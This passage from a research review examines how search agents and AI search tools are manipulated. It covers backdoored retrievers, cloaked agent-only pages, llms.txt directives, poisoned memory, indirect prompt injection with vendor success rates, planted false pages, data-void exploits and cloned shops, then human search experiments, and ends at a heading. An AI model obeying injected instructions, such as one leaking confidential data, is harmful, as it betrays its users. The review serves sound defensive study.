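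Such an attack has to work on queries the agent hasn't written yet. In the system Xu and colleagues tested, each search combined the user's question with the agent's query, so a trigger word in the question stayed active however the agent reworded its searches. In a system that sends only the agent's query, the attack would presumably fail whenever the agent left out the trigger word.

One version of the backdoor made the retriever return irrelevant passages. On a 100-point score for overlap with the correct answer, agents lost 19 to 31 points when the trigger was present, while their scores on other questions changed by less than two points. Scores also fell when no one had planted the trigger. On 90 ordinary questions that already contained the trigger word "author", they were 14 to 35 points lower than with the original retriever.

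A second version kept returning the same article about Pavia Cathedral. On at least 99.8% of triggered questions, the article appeared among the top three results in every round. The agents responded to the poor results by searching more, from an average of 2.2 rounds to 3.0 in one test, but their score still fell from 57 to 28.

Every check these agents made went through the tool that the attacker had supplied. Static retrieval is open to this attack too, since a bad retriever can spoil a single search. The agent's disadvantage is that searching again, its usual remedy, no longer helps. The experiment shows only that an attacker can keep agents from the right answer. It couldn't show whether an attacker can lead them to a particular wrong answer, because the cathedral had nothing to do with the questions.

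An attacker could also offer a search tool and try to get agents to pick it. An agent with several tools typically chooses between them by reading short descriptions, which the tools' providers write. This attack wouldn't work on a passive receiver, which has no tools to choose from. Luo and colleagues cite a 2026 attack by Shi and others as evidence that the choice between search tools is vulnerable, but none of the 34 studies in their review examined an attacker who controls a search service or tool server. The recommendations of non-existent skills in SearchGEO are related evidence, although they resulted from false web pages rather than the tools' own descriptions.

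### Searching too long or stopping too soon

Xu and colleagues built a third backdoor to waste the agent's time. They trained the retriever to favour passages that rarely came just before an agent decided to stop. At the strongest setting, the trigger made agents search 78% to 88% longer and take 80% to 126% more time. The agents also processed over 80% more text, yet their scores fell by 24 to 29 points.

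An attacker can't make a model run extra searches under static retrieval, but he can still waste its effort. *OverThink* (2025) describes an attack that plants decoy problems in retrieved text so that a reasoning model spends longer thinking. Wasting resources is therefore an older kind of attack, but an agent with no limit on its searches can be made to waste more.

A seller would gain more by getting the agent to read his page and then stop searching, because forcing an agent to keep searching halved the attack success rate in a test by Dong and colleagues. A page that seems to answer every question a shopper might have could do this. The method used by Xu and colleagues could also favour passages that tend to precede stopping, but they report results only for longer searches. How often an attacker could make an agent stop early is unknown. Only one of the 34 studies reviewed by Luo and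 colleagues dealt with cost or availability at all.

### Pages that only agents see

*Cloaking* means showing different content to different visitors at the same web address. *A Whole New World* (2025) lists three ways for a website to tell visitors apart: the name their software declares, their network address, and whether their software runs the page's scripts. Spammers were using cloaking against search engines two decades ago. A person who clicked on a cloaked search result saw the page, but the user of an agent sees only the agent's answer, and if he opens a cited source, he may find a harmless version.

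Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, tested 4,705 popular sites for this in October 2026. They fetched each page as an ordinary browser and, within a minute or two, as a self-declared AI agent. They also fetched each page repeatedly as a browser to measure how much it changes between ordinary visits. When they identified themselves as ChatGPT's page fetcher, 74% of sites returned the same page, 21% refused the request and 5% returned an altered page.

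Most of the altered pages had nothing to do with AI, since an unknown research bot received nearly as many as the AI agents did. Only four sites sent declared AI agents text addressed to AI that browsers didn't get. On three of them, the text concerned technical documentation. The fourth, a major news publisher, served AI agents a bank's sponsored copy that it left out of the page for people and Google's crawler.

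The method found 97% of the differences that the researchers planted to test it, so cloaking based on a visitor's declared name is probably rare on popular sites. But a careful attacker would also check the visitor's network address. The researchers could not send requests from an AI company's addresses, so such an attacker would have shown them the ordinary page. Attackers would cloak the pages they were promoting, and few of those would be on a list of the most popular sites.

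Some sites address AI models openly, through a file called llms.txt. About 17% of the domains the researchers reached publish one, and around 70 sites use it to tell models how to describe them or which of their products to recommend. In tests on six models, answers matched these requests more often when the file contained them than when it didn't, even if the prompt marked the file as untrusted.

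The refusals could also help an attacker. Suppose a seller controls three of an agent's ten search results. If a fifth of the honest sites refuse the agent and the seller's sites never do, the seller's share of the pages it can read rises from 30% to 35%. This is mainly a problem for agents that can't prove who runs them. Anthropic's page fetcher, which connects from addresses the company has published, retrieved 77% of the pages that sites had refused to the researchers' imitation of it.

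A passive receiver avoids cloaking if the user pastes in text he saw himself. Static retrieval doesn't offer this protection, because software still fetches the pages.

### False claims saved for later

Many agents keep notes. The three research systems that Zhang and colleagues attacked all store sources, interim findings and earlier searches, and write their reports from them. A false claim may look less suspicious in the agent's own notes, without the page it came from. Something similar happened within a single task in the experiment by Pan and colleagues, where the deeper reports showed less of the attacker's slant but kept his premises.

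If an agent keeps its notes from one task to the next, small risks add up. If each task has a 2% chance of adding a false claim to the agent's memory, the chance that the memory contains at least one after 50 tasks is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. An agent that starts afresh each time still faces only a 2% risk on its next task. This assumes that the agent never checks or deletes what it has saved. A saved claim does harm only if the agent retrieves it in a later task.

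Luo and colleagues mention an attack from 2024, *AgentPoison*, that extended poisoning to agents' memory. The tests by Zhang and colleagues ended with a single report, so they don't show how long a false claim would last or how often an agent would reuse it. A chatbot that never searches can also save what a user pastes in, but a search agent's memory is more exposed because it can fill up with strangers' text that the user has never seen.

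### Instructions in the text

In indirect prompt injection, which Greshake and colleagues described in 2023, reading leads directly to action. It doesn't require a search agent. Under static retrieval, the model receives the user's request and the retrieved pages together and has to identify which parts are instructions. In tests by Shen and colleagues, a single injected instruction among ten documents made a model much less accurate.

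A model that can only answer questions can do only limited damage when it follows a malicious instruction. According to Anthropic, browsing increases the risk in two ways. Every page, advertisement and script the agent loads could contain such an instruction, and the agent can follow links, fill in forms, click buttons and download files. Luo and colleagues describe a 2025 demonstration by Rall and others in which a malicious website made an agent look up a company's confidential data and send it to the attacker.

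AI companies now publish their own measurements. In September 2026, Anthropic reported these attack success rates for Claude Fable 5.1, with and without additional safeguards that look for injected instructions:

| Setting | Without these safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Controlling a computer | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browsing | 2.6% | 0% |

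In the browsing test, the safeguards also blocked dangerous actions. In the coding and computer-control tests, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario. It had also practised on the same scenarios, which a real attacker usually can't do. Repeated attempts greatly improved the attacker's chances. In the first coding test, fewer than one in ten attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios.

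The coding figures reflect the product more than the model, because a separate safeguard against cyberattacks passed most of the coding requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The stronger attacker succeeded only on those requests, and Fable 5.1 resisted in all 2,826 cases that it handled. Other recent models did worse. Claude Opus 5, for example, followed the same attacker's injected instructions in 91% of attempts when tested without the additional safeguards.

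Anthropic's report also gives results from a shared benchmark of 1,804 attacks, most of them from public competitions in which people tried to trick AI agents. An attacker given 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of succeeding at least once against Fable 5.1 and a 9.2% chance against Gemini 3.7 Flash. For most other companies' models, the figure was between 24% and 53%.

OpenAI's tests show that instructions hidden in content are much harder to guard against than a user's own attacks. Attacks hidden in web pages, emails or files succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time, compared with about 0.05% for attacks by the user, according to the company's August 2026 figures in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Safeguards outside the model can greatly reduce the success rate. In a May 2026 browser test, they cut it from 31.5% to 0.5% for Claude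 Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports.

Even a very low success rate can be worthwhile for an attacker who reaches many agents. Anthropic gives the example of sending the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes. If an agent read each email and had a 0.1% chance of obeying it, the attacker would take control of one agent on average.

Injected instructions are already on the web, but they are rare. Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 instructions on 11,700 pages, roughly one page in 100,000. About 70% were in parts of the page that browsers don't display, and a few templates accounted for most cases. Chen, Chen and Karray describe the instructions found by two such scans as mostly crude, and the models tested ignored most of them. An agent's risk could be far above or below one in 100,000, because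 attackers can put instructions on pages agents are likely to open.

### Refusing commands but believing evidence

Some researchers argue that strong models now resist most hidden instructions and that false evidence is the bigger weakness. The experiments mostly support this for product recommendations. In the agenda-seeding study, adding an instruction to the pages of praise made no reliable difference, while the invented measure changed many rankings. A detector removed every page that contained an instruction and no honest pages, but it had no effect on agenda seeding, whose pages contained no instructions. In SearchGEO, made-up facts in hidden text worked better than hidden commands on the model most vulnerable to them.

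However, these experiments compare a simple instruction with carefully designed false evidence. Luo and colleagues added only one sentence to each page. Anthropic's stronger attacker, by contrast, had trained on many different attacks and succeeded in most attempts against several models that lacked the additional safeguards. A seller with a similar attacker might do much better with instructions than these experiments suggest.

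The two attacks also differ in how much they can harm the user. False evidence may lead the user to buy a bad power bank, while an agent that follows an injected instruction may send their private messages to a stranger. A 1% success rate for injected instructions could be worse for the user than a 28% rate for false evidence. Injection tests count only whether a model carries out a command, so a model that passes them may still be misled by the seller's reviews.

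## Evidence from AI search tools in public use

Researchers usually can't see or change what a commercial AI search tool retrieves, so few experiments so far have tested one from search to answer. Researchers can still publish a false page and wait for a tool to find it, or ask a tool many questions and check the answers. These tests and reports of real attacks show that outsiders can get false claims and fraudulent links into the answers of popular tools, sometimes for a few dollars.

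A planted page that manipulates a search tool's answer proves only that the attack is possible. An audit can estimate how often bad answers occur, but only for the questions the auditors chose. Neither method compares the same model with and without search, so this evidence can't settle whether searching makes a model safer.

### False pages planted as a test

In February 2026, a BBC journalist got several major AI search tools to describe him as a champion hot-dog eater, a title he had made up. A single page on his own website was enough, according to *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026), a report by the internet security company Netcraft. Fake products have also been planted. A Chinese television investigation in March 2026 featured an invented fitness tracker called the Apollo-9, and Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions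 an invented deodorant brand that ChatGPT recommended over real products.

Stories like these are a biased sample, since journalists have little to report when an attempt at manipulation fails. *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment*, by the marketing-software company Ahrefs, also reports failed attempts. The company invented a brand called Xarumei and put 56 questions about it to several tools. In the first phase, ChatGPT answered 53 or 54 of them well, and Gemini often did not treat the brand as real because it found no trace of it. Perplexity failed about 40% of the questions, partly because it confused Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi, which is an error but not a result of manipulation.

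Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, ran a much larger test on ten tools: ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok, Perplexity and six Chinese ones. In April 2026, they wrote articles on three topics and posted them on nine sites that accept posts from the public, such as Medium and YouTube. Each article contained invented names and numbers that the researchers could recognize in an answer. They then asked every tool five questions a day about each topic for a week. The percentages below cover only tools that cited an article, starting from the day they first did so:

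| Topic | Tools that cited an article | Answers citing one | Answers repeating an invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented spaceflight technique | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| An invented split keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

All four non-Chinese tools cited the invented technique, though a tool can cite a source without accepting its claims. Perplexity cited the articles about the technique in 37% of answers but never repeated an invented detail, while the Chinese tool Doubao repeated one in 66% of answers. Liu and colleagues did not record whether the answers expressed any doubt, so their figures are closer to measuring how often the tools were exposed to the false information than how often they were fooled.

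### Why some topics got through

Much of the difference between those two topics is probably because nobody else had written about the Cactus Gravity Protocol, whereas the web is full of opinions about AI and programmers. But the keyboard was just as new as the protocol, and only three tools cited the articles about it. The questions also differed. Those about the protocol began by asking for a definition, while those about the keyboard asked whether it suited a particular use, how it compared with others and whether to buy it. A tool can answer such questions from pages about real keyboards. Liu and colleagues note that topic, competition and type of question all changed together, so their data can't separate these causes.

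A follow-up tested ten more invented topics with only three posts on each. Nine of the ten got into at least three tools' answers, and about a third of all 2,100 answers cited a post. The three household or consumer products again did worst, with zero, three and four tools citing them. The other seven topics, including a theme park, a bookstore and a television show, each appeared in the answers of five to eight tools. This fits the idea that products face more competition, although three products are too few to be sure.

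The attack failed completely for only one product, a scented storage box. The tools seem to have misread or changed the product's name, so they searched for the wrong thing. When an attack depends on a tool's queries, a bad query can stop it as easily as a clever one.

Whether a post was cited depended as much on the tool as on the topic. DeepSeek cited none of the posts on any of these 13 topics. Qwen cited no posts about the invented technique, but it cited both the keyboard and the opinion articles on the first day.

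### Choosing where to post

Before posting anything, Liu and colleagues asked the ten tools 120 ordinary questions and counted 17,211 citations. The 20 most-cited sites received 20.5% of DeepSeek's citations and 70.8% of those from Wenxin, a tool made by the search company Baidu. Wenxin also cited Baidu's own sites almost 14 times as often as other tools did. An attacker can therefore ask a tool harmless questions, see which sites it cites most and post there. Opening an account and posting were both fairly easy on 15 of the 22 publishing sites that the researchers tried to join.

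The choice of site made a large difference. For each of five obscure travel destinations, the researchers posted one article on a site the tools often cited and a matching one on a site they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site appeared first every time. On the other sites, the best result took 20 posts, and a self-hosted blog with 40 posts received no citations within a week.

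Posting more articles on a favoured site increased citations, but with diminishing returns. One article on the Chinese site Sohu produced 24 citations across the ten tools, and 20 articles produced 128. The test used a different invented topic for each number of articles, so the topics may account for part of the increase.

Companies already sell this kind of work. Liu and colleagues surveyed 13 providers of generative engine optimization, whose advertised entry prices ranged from $280 a year to $2,500 a month. They then bought a $14 package from a seller to promote an invented medical-imaging method. Within 28 minutes of payment, the seller had published 13 posts on five sites, using accounts that had previously posted about unrelated businesses. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated invented details from it. The purchase shows that an attacker needs neither skill nor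 much money, but a single purchase can't show how often such services succeed.

### Filling a data void

The Cactus Gravity Protocol was a data void, and attackers can create such voids on purpose. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, tested five ways of doing so that Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd had described for ordinary search engines:

- *Breaking news.* The attacker attaches a claim to a recent event before reliable reports cover it. One test page explained why small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were all red.
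- *New terms.* The attacker coins a phrase, such as "algorithmic sanctuary zones", and publishes the only pages that define it.
- *Outdated terms.* The attacker gives an old phrase a new meaning. "Heart balm actions", once lawsuits over emotional harm, became emotional-security claims for pregnant women.
- *Fragmented concepts.* The attacker renames something familiar, so that people who search for the new name miss the good pages about the old one. Two-factor authentication became "dual proof login shielding".
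- *Loaded questions.* The attacker gets people to ask a question with a false premise, such as why governments use 5G towers to push people into rural areas.

The researchers invented 56 such topics, published one page on each, and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them 25 days later. Content from the page, or a link to it, appeared in 31% of the 504 responses. The result depended heavily on where the page was:

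| Location of the page | ChatGPT | Gemini | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website more than six years old | 38% | 78% | 52% |
| New website, submitted to Google by hand | 43% | 14% | 30% |
| New website, not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Breaking news worked best and loaded questions worst, perhaps because loaded questions make models more cautious. Writing the page in a style meant to attract AI citations had no detectable effect, and most rewriting methods also had weak results in laboratory tests.

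Of the 149 responses that used or cited a page's content, only 26.8% included a warning or any expression of doubt. When the question sounded skeptical, 41% of these responses included a warning, compared with 16% when it was neutral. Skepticism had much less effect on whether the false content appeared at all. Responses to skeptical questions included it 28% of the time and responses to neutral ones 31%, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding more of the page's own vocabulary to a neutral question raised that rate from 31% to 39%. A person who has picked up an attacker's phrases from a forum may therefore be more likely to get the attacker's answer.

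The 31% applies only to people the attacker has already led to the topic, because the questions used the attacker's terms or framing. For example, it covers a parent who asks about a supplement that doesn't exist, but not a parent who asks which supplements are safe for children. Guerra and colleagues also didn't test well-covered topics for comparison, so their study can't show how much of the success was due to the void.

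### Audits of shopping and login links

Auditors instead count the mistakes the tools already make, without publishing anything themselves. In September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeiting, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands, including Lululemon and Le Creuset. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) gives some of the questions, such as which websites are best for buying a brand and whether the brand ships internationally.

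Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, reports an audit of 6,795 answers in which risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, or about 9% overall. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without a warning and 9% advised against it. About 5% of all answers therefore recommended a risky shop. ChatGPT warned users in 24% of its answers that included a risky site. If each tool gave the same number of answers, most of the warnings in the audit came from ChatGPT.

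Some of these failures can happen without an attacker. Podqi's risky category included abandoned web addresses as well as shops that impersonate a brand or appear to sell counterfeits. The tools also invented regional shops for brands that have none, and 16% of answers to questions about regional sites and international delivery contained risky addresses. Perplexity called an unrelated site the official Stüssy shop and said its goods were authentic. An abandoned address may be harmless today, but a fraudster can take it over and benefit from the tool's earlier mistake.

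Podqi sells protection against this problem, so it has an interest in finding a lot of it. It also wrote the questions, which may not resemble what shoppers ask. The share of answers with risky sites fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds in the same month, so even a careful estimate may soon be out of date.

Netcraft found a much lower rate in June 2026, when it asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity how to reach the login pages of banks and retailers. Of 2,905 answers, 1.7% contained a malicious link. In one, Copilot's first link was a phishing page that imitated the bank Wells Fargo. Netcraft counted only malicious links and asked about some of the world's largest brands, while Podqi used a wider definition and included small brands. Podqi found risky sites about twice as often for small brands as for well-known ones.

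The closest comparison with models that don't search is an earlier Netcraft test, from 2025, in which 34% of the websites that AI assistants named did not belong to the brand in question. Most of these were addresses that the models had made up and nobody was using. A criminal could register such an address and wait for the model to send customers there. The tools with search instead tended to pick up pages that criminals had already built.

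The two figures can't show which arrangement is safer, because one counts all wrong websites, the other counts answers with malicious links, and the models changed in between. They do show that the danger remains without search. A scammer can't use search rankings to reach a model that answers from memory, but the model's predictable mistakes can be just as useful to him.

### Cloned shops

Criminals have already used the kind of data void that researchers create. The British shoe and bag retailer Russell & Bromley became insolvent in January 2026, and the clothing chain Next took it over. The retailer no longer had its own website, but people kept looking for the brand. Scammers set up copies of the old online shop that offered discounts of up to 80%, took orders and stole payment details. According to TechSpot's *PSA* (2026), the scam-checking service Ask Silver found links to such copies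 in ChatGPT's shopping results.

Ask Silver also found ChatGPT linking to copies of the website of Dunelm, a home-furnishings chain whose official site is still online. So the attack doesn't require a void, though a void makes it easier. These reports don't include figures for how often ChatGPT showed the links or how many people lost money through them. The same shops might also have fooled people using an ordinary search engine.

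### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites that AI tools sometimes cite. One explanation is that its operators flood the web with articles to seed chatbots with their claims, a tactic some researchers call LLM grooming. Another is that the tools cite these sites when there is little else to find on a topic, a gap known as a data void. In a 2025 study summarized by Guerra and colleagues, Maxim Alyukov and others examined several popular chatbots and attributed their citations of Kremlin-linked sites to data voids rather than flooding.

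If flooding works, the sites should turn up even in answers on subjects that reliable outlets cover well. If voids are responsible, the sites should turn up mainly on obscure questions, and publishing good information on those questions should push them out. The planted tests favour the void explanation. One page was often enough to fill a void, but nine articles on the much-discussed question of AI and programmers reached only three of ten tools.

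But the number of pages still matters. Liu and colleagues got more citations with more articles on an invented topic, and a network that publishes on everything will eventually fill some information gaps by accident. An observational study of chatbots' answers can show where the sites appear, but not what their operators intended. The operators may well be trying to influence chatbots and succeeding only where nobody else has written. The title of the study by Alyukov and others contrasts information gaps with manipulation, but under the broad definition used for comparing agents, a page written to mislead a chatbot is manipulation even if it works only because of a gap.

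### How the companies have responded

Antipov reports that Google and OpenAI responded to Podqi's audit by saying they continue to improve the accuracy of their answers and their protection against deceptive sites. Perplexity pointed to its good results in independent tests and acknowledged that no tool is perfectly accurate.

OpenAI removed the cloned shops from its search index and said users can report sites that break its policies, according to TechStory. An adviser at Ask Silver had suggested that scammers might have poisoned the language model's training data. OpenAI's remedy better fits the simpler explanation that ChatGPT found the shops by searching, since removing a page from an index doesn't change what a model learned in training.

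Taking a page down doesn't always remove it from answers immediately. Liu and colleagues deleted all their articles after 11 days, and Doubao was still citing the ones about the invented technique on each of the next four days. The researchers reported their findings to all ten companies. Six of them, including OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, acknowledged the report and said they would take it into account.

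Guerra and colleagues reported another weakness to OpenAI. ChatGPT's web interface revealed the detailed search queries the model wrote, so an attacker could read them instead of guessing them.

Stricter enforcement by the sites that host the posts may not help much, because Liu and colleagues designed their posts to follow each site's rules. A site that checks posts only against its own rules has no reason to consider whether an AI tool might later cite them as evidence, and the AI company has no control over who can post there. Automated filters do stop cruder attempts. Netcraft cites another study from Fudan University, which found that AI search engines filtered out 99.78% of traditional search-spam attacks, but content written specifically for AI retrieval got through about twice as often.

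Liu and colleagues suggest that AI companies limit how much an answer can rely on any one site, give less weight to very recent posts by the public, and look for groups of similar posts published at almost the same time. They haven't tested any of these measures. Limiting reliance on one site could make answers worse on narrow subjects, where a single specialist site may be the best source.

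## Experiments on people who search for themselves

Outsiders can't turn search on and off inside a commercial AI tool, but researchers can randomly assign people to look something up or not. In the largest set of such experiments, people who searched to check a false news article were more likely to believe it than people who didn't search. They may have asked questions that led to confirming answers, the search engine may have returned bad results, or they may have trusted a claim more because they had found support for it themselves. Other experiments help separate these causes.

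### Checking a false article

Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, ran five experiments in the United States between late 2019 and late 2021. They picked popular articles from mainstream and low-quality news sites and, in most of the studies, sent them to participants within three days of publication. An article counted as false or misleading if that was the most common verdict among the professional fact-checkers who judged it.

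In two studies, the researchers asked one group to search and compared it with another group. In the other three, people rated an article, searched, and then rated it again:

| Study | Articles | People who rated a false article | Increase in the share rating it true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups | New | 1,748 | 5.7 points |
| 2. Before and after | New | 1,010 | 7.1 points |
| 3. Before and after | Same as study 2, months later | 982 | 6.6 points |
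| 4. Before and after | New, about COVID-19 | 386 | 6.7 points |
| 5. Separate groups, searches recorded | New | 1,072 | 10.7 points |

In the first four studies, searching raised the number of people who believed a false article by about a fifth. In study 2, 17.6% of those who had correctly rated an article as false changed their answer to true after searching, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated it as true changed to false. The before-and-after studies had no group that rated the article twice without searching, so simply reconsidering the article may explain some of the changes, but this doesn't apply to the results of studies 1 and 5.

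The fact-checkers often disagreed with each other. When Aslett and colleagues left out the more disputed articles, the effect pointed in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in two of four studies.

Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, by 7.2 points in study 1 and 15 points in study 5. Both increases were larger than those for false articles, so someone who mostly checks true news might be better off searching. But an attacker still gains from any increase in belief in the false article.

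Everyone in these experiments had already read the false article, so the experiments test whether searching corrects people's judgment of it, not whether searching makes people more likely to encounter false articles. The comparison group judged the article without being asked to search, so it differs from a model under static retrieval, which gets the results of one search. Some of the articles may also have been honest errors, so the results concern false information in general, not only manipulation.

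### What the searchers found

In study 5, a browser extension recorded what people typed into Google and the results they got. When people checked a false article, 38% saw at least one result from an unreliable news site, compared with 15% when they checked a true one. Belief in false articles rose among people who got at least a tenth of their results from unreliable sites, but not among people whose results all came from very reliable ones.

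Results depended heavily on the wording of the query. Among queries that copied the false article's headline or web address, 77% returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. Part of the gap arose because the copied queries found the original article again, but with that article excluded the figures were still 57% and 18%. One headline warned of an "engineered famine", and searching for its wording led people into a data void. Of the queries that included "engineered", 63% returned an unreliable result, while none of those that mentioned only "famine" did.

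Copying can't be the whole explanation, since only about 9% of queries were copies and most of the unreliable results came from other queries. Aslett and colleagues also didn't assign the results at random. People who paste in a headline may be more trusting to begin with, so bad results may not have caused all of the extra belief.

Some studies found that searching helps. *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* reports that it reduced false beliefs whatever the searcher's goal. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after searching, and the average score fell from 2.2 to 1.9. This was a before-and-after comparison, and the scores were low from the start. Searching may work better on claims that others have already debunked, although Aslett and colleagues still found that it did harm months after the claims were published.

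### Changing only the order of results

Researchers have to control search results to isolate the effect of bias in them. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson did this in a 2015 study that Epstein (2023) included in testimony to the US Senate. Participants read short biographies of political candidates, said whom they would vote for, and then had up to 15 minutes to use a mock search engine. Everyone got the same 30 real web pages, but the pages favouring one candidate came first for some people and last for others. Afterwards, participants said again whom they would vote for.

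The largest US experiment had 2,100 participants and used an Australian election that few of them knew about. In the groups with biased rankings, the number of people who chose the favoured candidate rose by 37.1%. In an experiment with 2,150 undecided voters during India's 2014 election, the rise was 10.6%.

These percentages are easy to misread, because they are relative to the number of people who already supported the favoured candidate:

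| Experiment | Chose the favoured candidate before searching | After searching | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| US participants, Australian election | 50.1% | 68.6% | 37.1% |
| Indian voters, Indian election | 33.9% | 37.4% | 10.6% |

The net shift was therefore about 19 people in 100 in the US experiment and fewer than 4 in 100 in the Indian one. The computer scientist Katharina Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, criticizes Epstein and Robertson for treating the relative increase as the share of undecided voters that a search engine could sway. The relative increase is about twice that share with two candidates and three times with three. Epstein and Robertson's much-quoted figure of "20% or more" also depends on recalculating the Indian result without 56 people who turned against the favoured candidate, which raises the increase from 10.6% to 19.8%.

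In *Could Google Rig the 2016 Election?* (The Daily Beast, 2015), the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Kaiser Fung accept that the effect is real, since all 60 comparisons they counted went in the predicted direction. But they argue that the experiments are weak evidence about elections, because participants answered questions immediately after reading what the researchers had told them to read, and the rankings were far more one-sided than those of a real search engine.

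Both objections matter less for a shopper who looks up an unknown power bank and buys one straight away. Prior knowledge matters in either case. In the US experiment, the increase was 38.7% among people who knew little about the candidates and 19.3% among those who knew more. Invented brands also fooled AI models most easily where the models had little knowledge of real brands.

### Replications and warnings

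In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017), Epstein, Robertson and colleagues repeated the experiment with a British election and 3,600 participants. Without a warning, support for the favoured candidate rose by 39.0%. A banner warning that the ranking was biased cut the increase to 22.1%, and labels showing which candidate each result favoured cut it to 13.8%. Only alternating the results between the two candidates removed the effect.

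When there was no warning, about 8% of participants showed that they had noticed the bias, but these people shifted further towards the favoured candidate than the others did. When there was a warning banner, the people who noticed the bias shifted slightly less than the rest. Recognizing a biased source therefore did not protect people by itself, and the same was true in experiments on AI models.

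The effect also appears outside elections. *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) tested 1,137 people on artificial intelligence, fracking and the origins of homosexuality, and found increases of 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8%. It excluded anyone with strong opinions on the topic. These replications came from Epstein's own institute.

Other studies found weaker effects. In *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024), which used debated topics, the level of bias in the results had no effect on how much people's attitudes changed. *Characterizing the Influence of Confirmation Bias on Web Search Behavior* found that people's prior beliefs affected which pages they opened but hardly changed during the search. Biased rankings may mainly influence people who have not yet made up their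 minds.

The manipulation in Epstein's experiments worked partly because participants could choose which web pages to open and when to stop. They spent most of their time on the first page of results. A passive receiver who had to read all 30 web pages would have seen both sides.

### Asking a question that expects its answer

An attacker doesn't have to control the search ranking if people's own queries favour his claim. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. Participants said what they believed about topics such as caffeine and nuclear energy, and then what they would type into a search engine. Their queries leaned towards what they already believed, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.24. The correlation was 0.34 when people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure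 about, although only 8% said they wanted to confirm their belief.

Leung and Urminsky tested whether one-sided queries change beliefs by randomly assigning people what to search for on Google, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Across six topics and 1,658 people, beliefs after the search differed in the direction of the assigned query, by between 0.29 standard deviations (crime rates) and 1.39 (nuclear energy). In a follow-up, people saw identical results but thought they came from different queries, and their beliefs did not differ. So the queries changed beliefs through the results they returned, not through the ideas their wording suggested.

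The effect extended to people's choices. Of 346 students in the Netherlands, half searched for the health benefits of caffeine and half for its risks. Afterwards, 52% of the first group and 36% of the second chose a caffeinated energy drink over a decaffeinated one.

In a small study of 130 people, searching a second time didn't weaken the tie between initial and final beliefs. Asking people beforehand to imagine the opposite query cut the gap between the two groups from 1.67 to 0.87 points on a seven-point scale. Broader results also helped. When the researchers secretly replaced people's own results with a balanced set, people found the replacements just as useful and relevant.

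Nobody in these studies tried to mislead the participants, and most topics had some truth on both sides. But an attacker could exploit the same habit by spreading a phrase that people will later search for, as happened with the "engineered famine" headline.

### Trusting what you found yourself

Some people also think a claim becomes more convincing when a person has worked to find it. Nieman Lab, writing about the study by Aslett and colleagues, calls this appeal to one's own authority "incredibly powerful". The conspiracy movement QAnon tells its followers to "do the research" themselves.

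None of the experiments above isolates the effect of searching itself. A good test would pair each searcher with someone who receives the same pages in the same order without having looked for them. If the searchers believed the claim more, the act of searching would explain the difference. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) used a similar method to compare trust in two formats, showing 4,927 Americans identical information as either an AI answer or ordinary search results.

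Study 5 offers weak evidence that searching alone doesn't make people trust a claim. If it did, belief should have risen even among people who got only very reliable results, but it didn't. However, the good results may have cancelled out any extra trust from searching.

### Asking about the source

The advice to "search for it" doesn't specify what to search for. *Lateral reading* means leaving a page to see what others say about its source, for example by looking up who runs the site rather than searching for the headline. This could help in a data void, because an attacker who has filled the search results for his claim may not have filled those for searches about himself. A seller with several fake review sites could still use each one to recommend the others.

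*Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news*, a companion paper to the one by Aslett and colleagues, supports this approach. Giving people information about an article's source made them better at telling true news from false, whereas encouraging them to search raised their belief in both. Participants in the five main studies received only limited guidance on how to search, so the harm from searching in those studies is not evidence against lateral reading.

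Training can change some habits. *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* compared 136 students in a course that taught lateral reading with 94 who took the ordinary course. Students reported how often they looked up a site's publisher on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (constantly). The trained group's average rose from 3.01 to 3.53, and the other group's rose from 2.76 to 2.97. The extra gain of 0.31 points is a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. The trained students did not report checking claims against another source more often (3.82 before the course and 3.81 after). These self-reports are only indirect evidence of how well students judge a site.

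### Ordinary search against AI search

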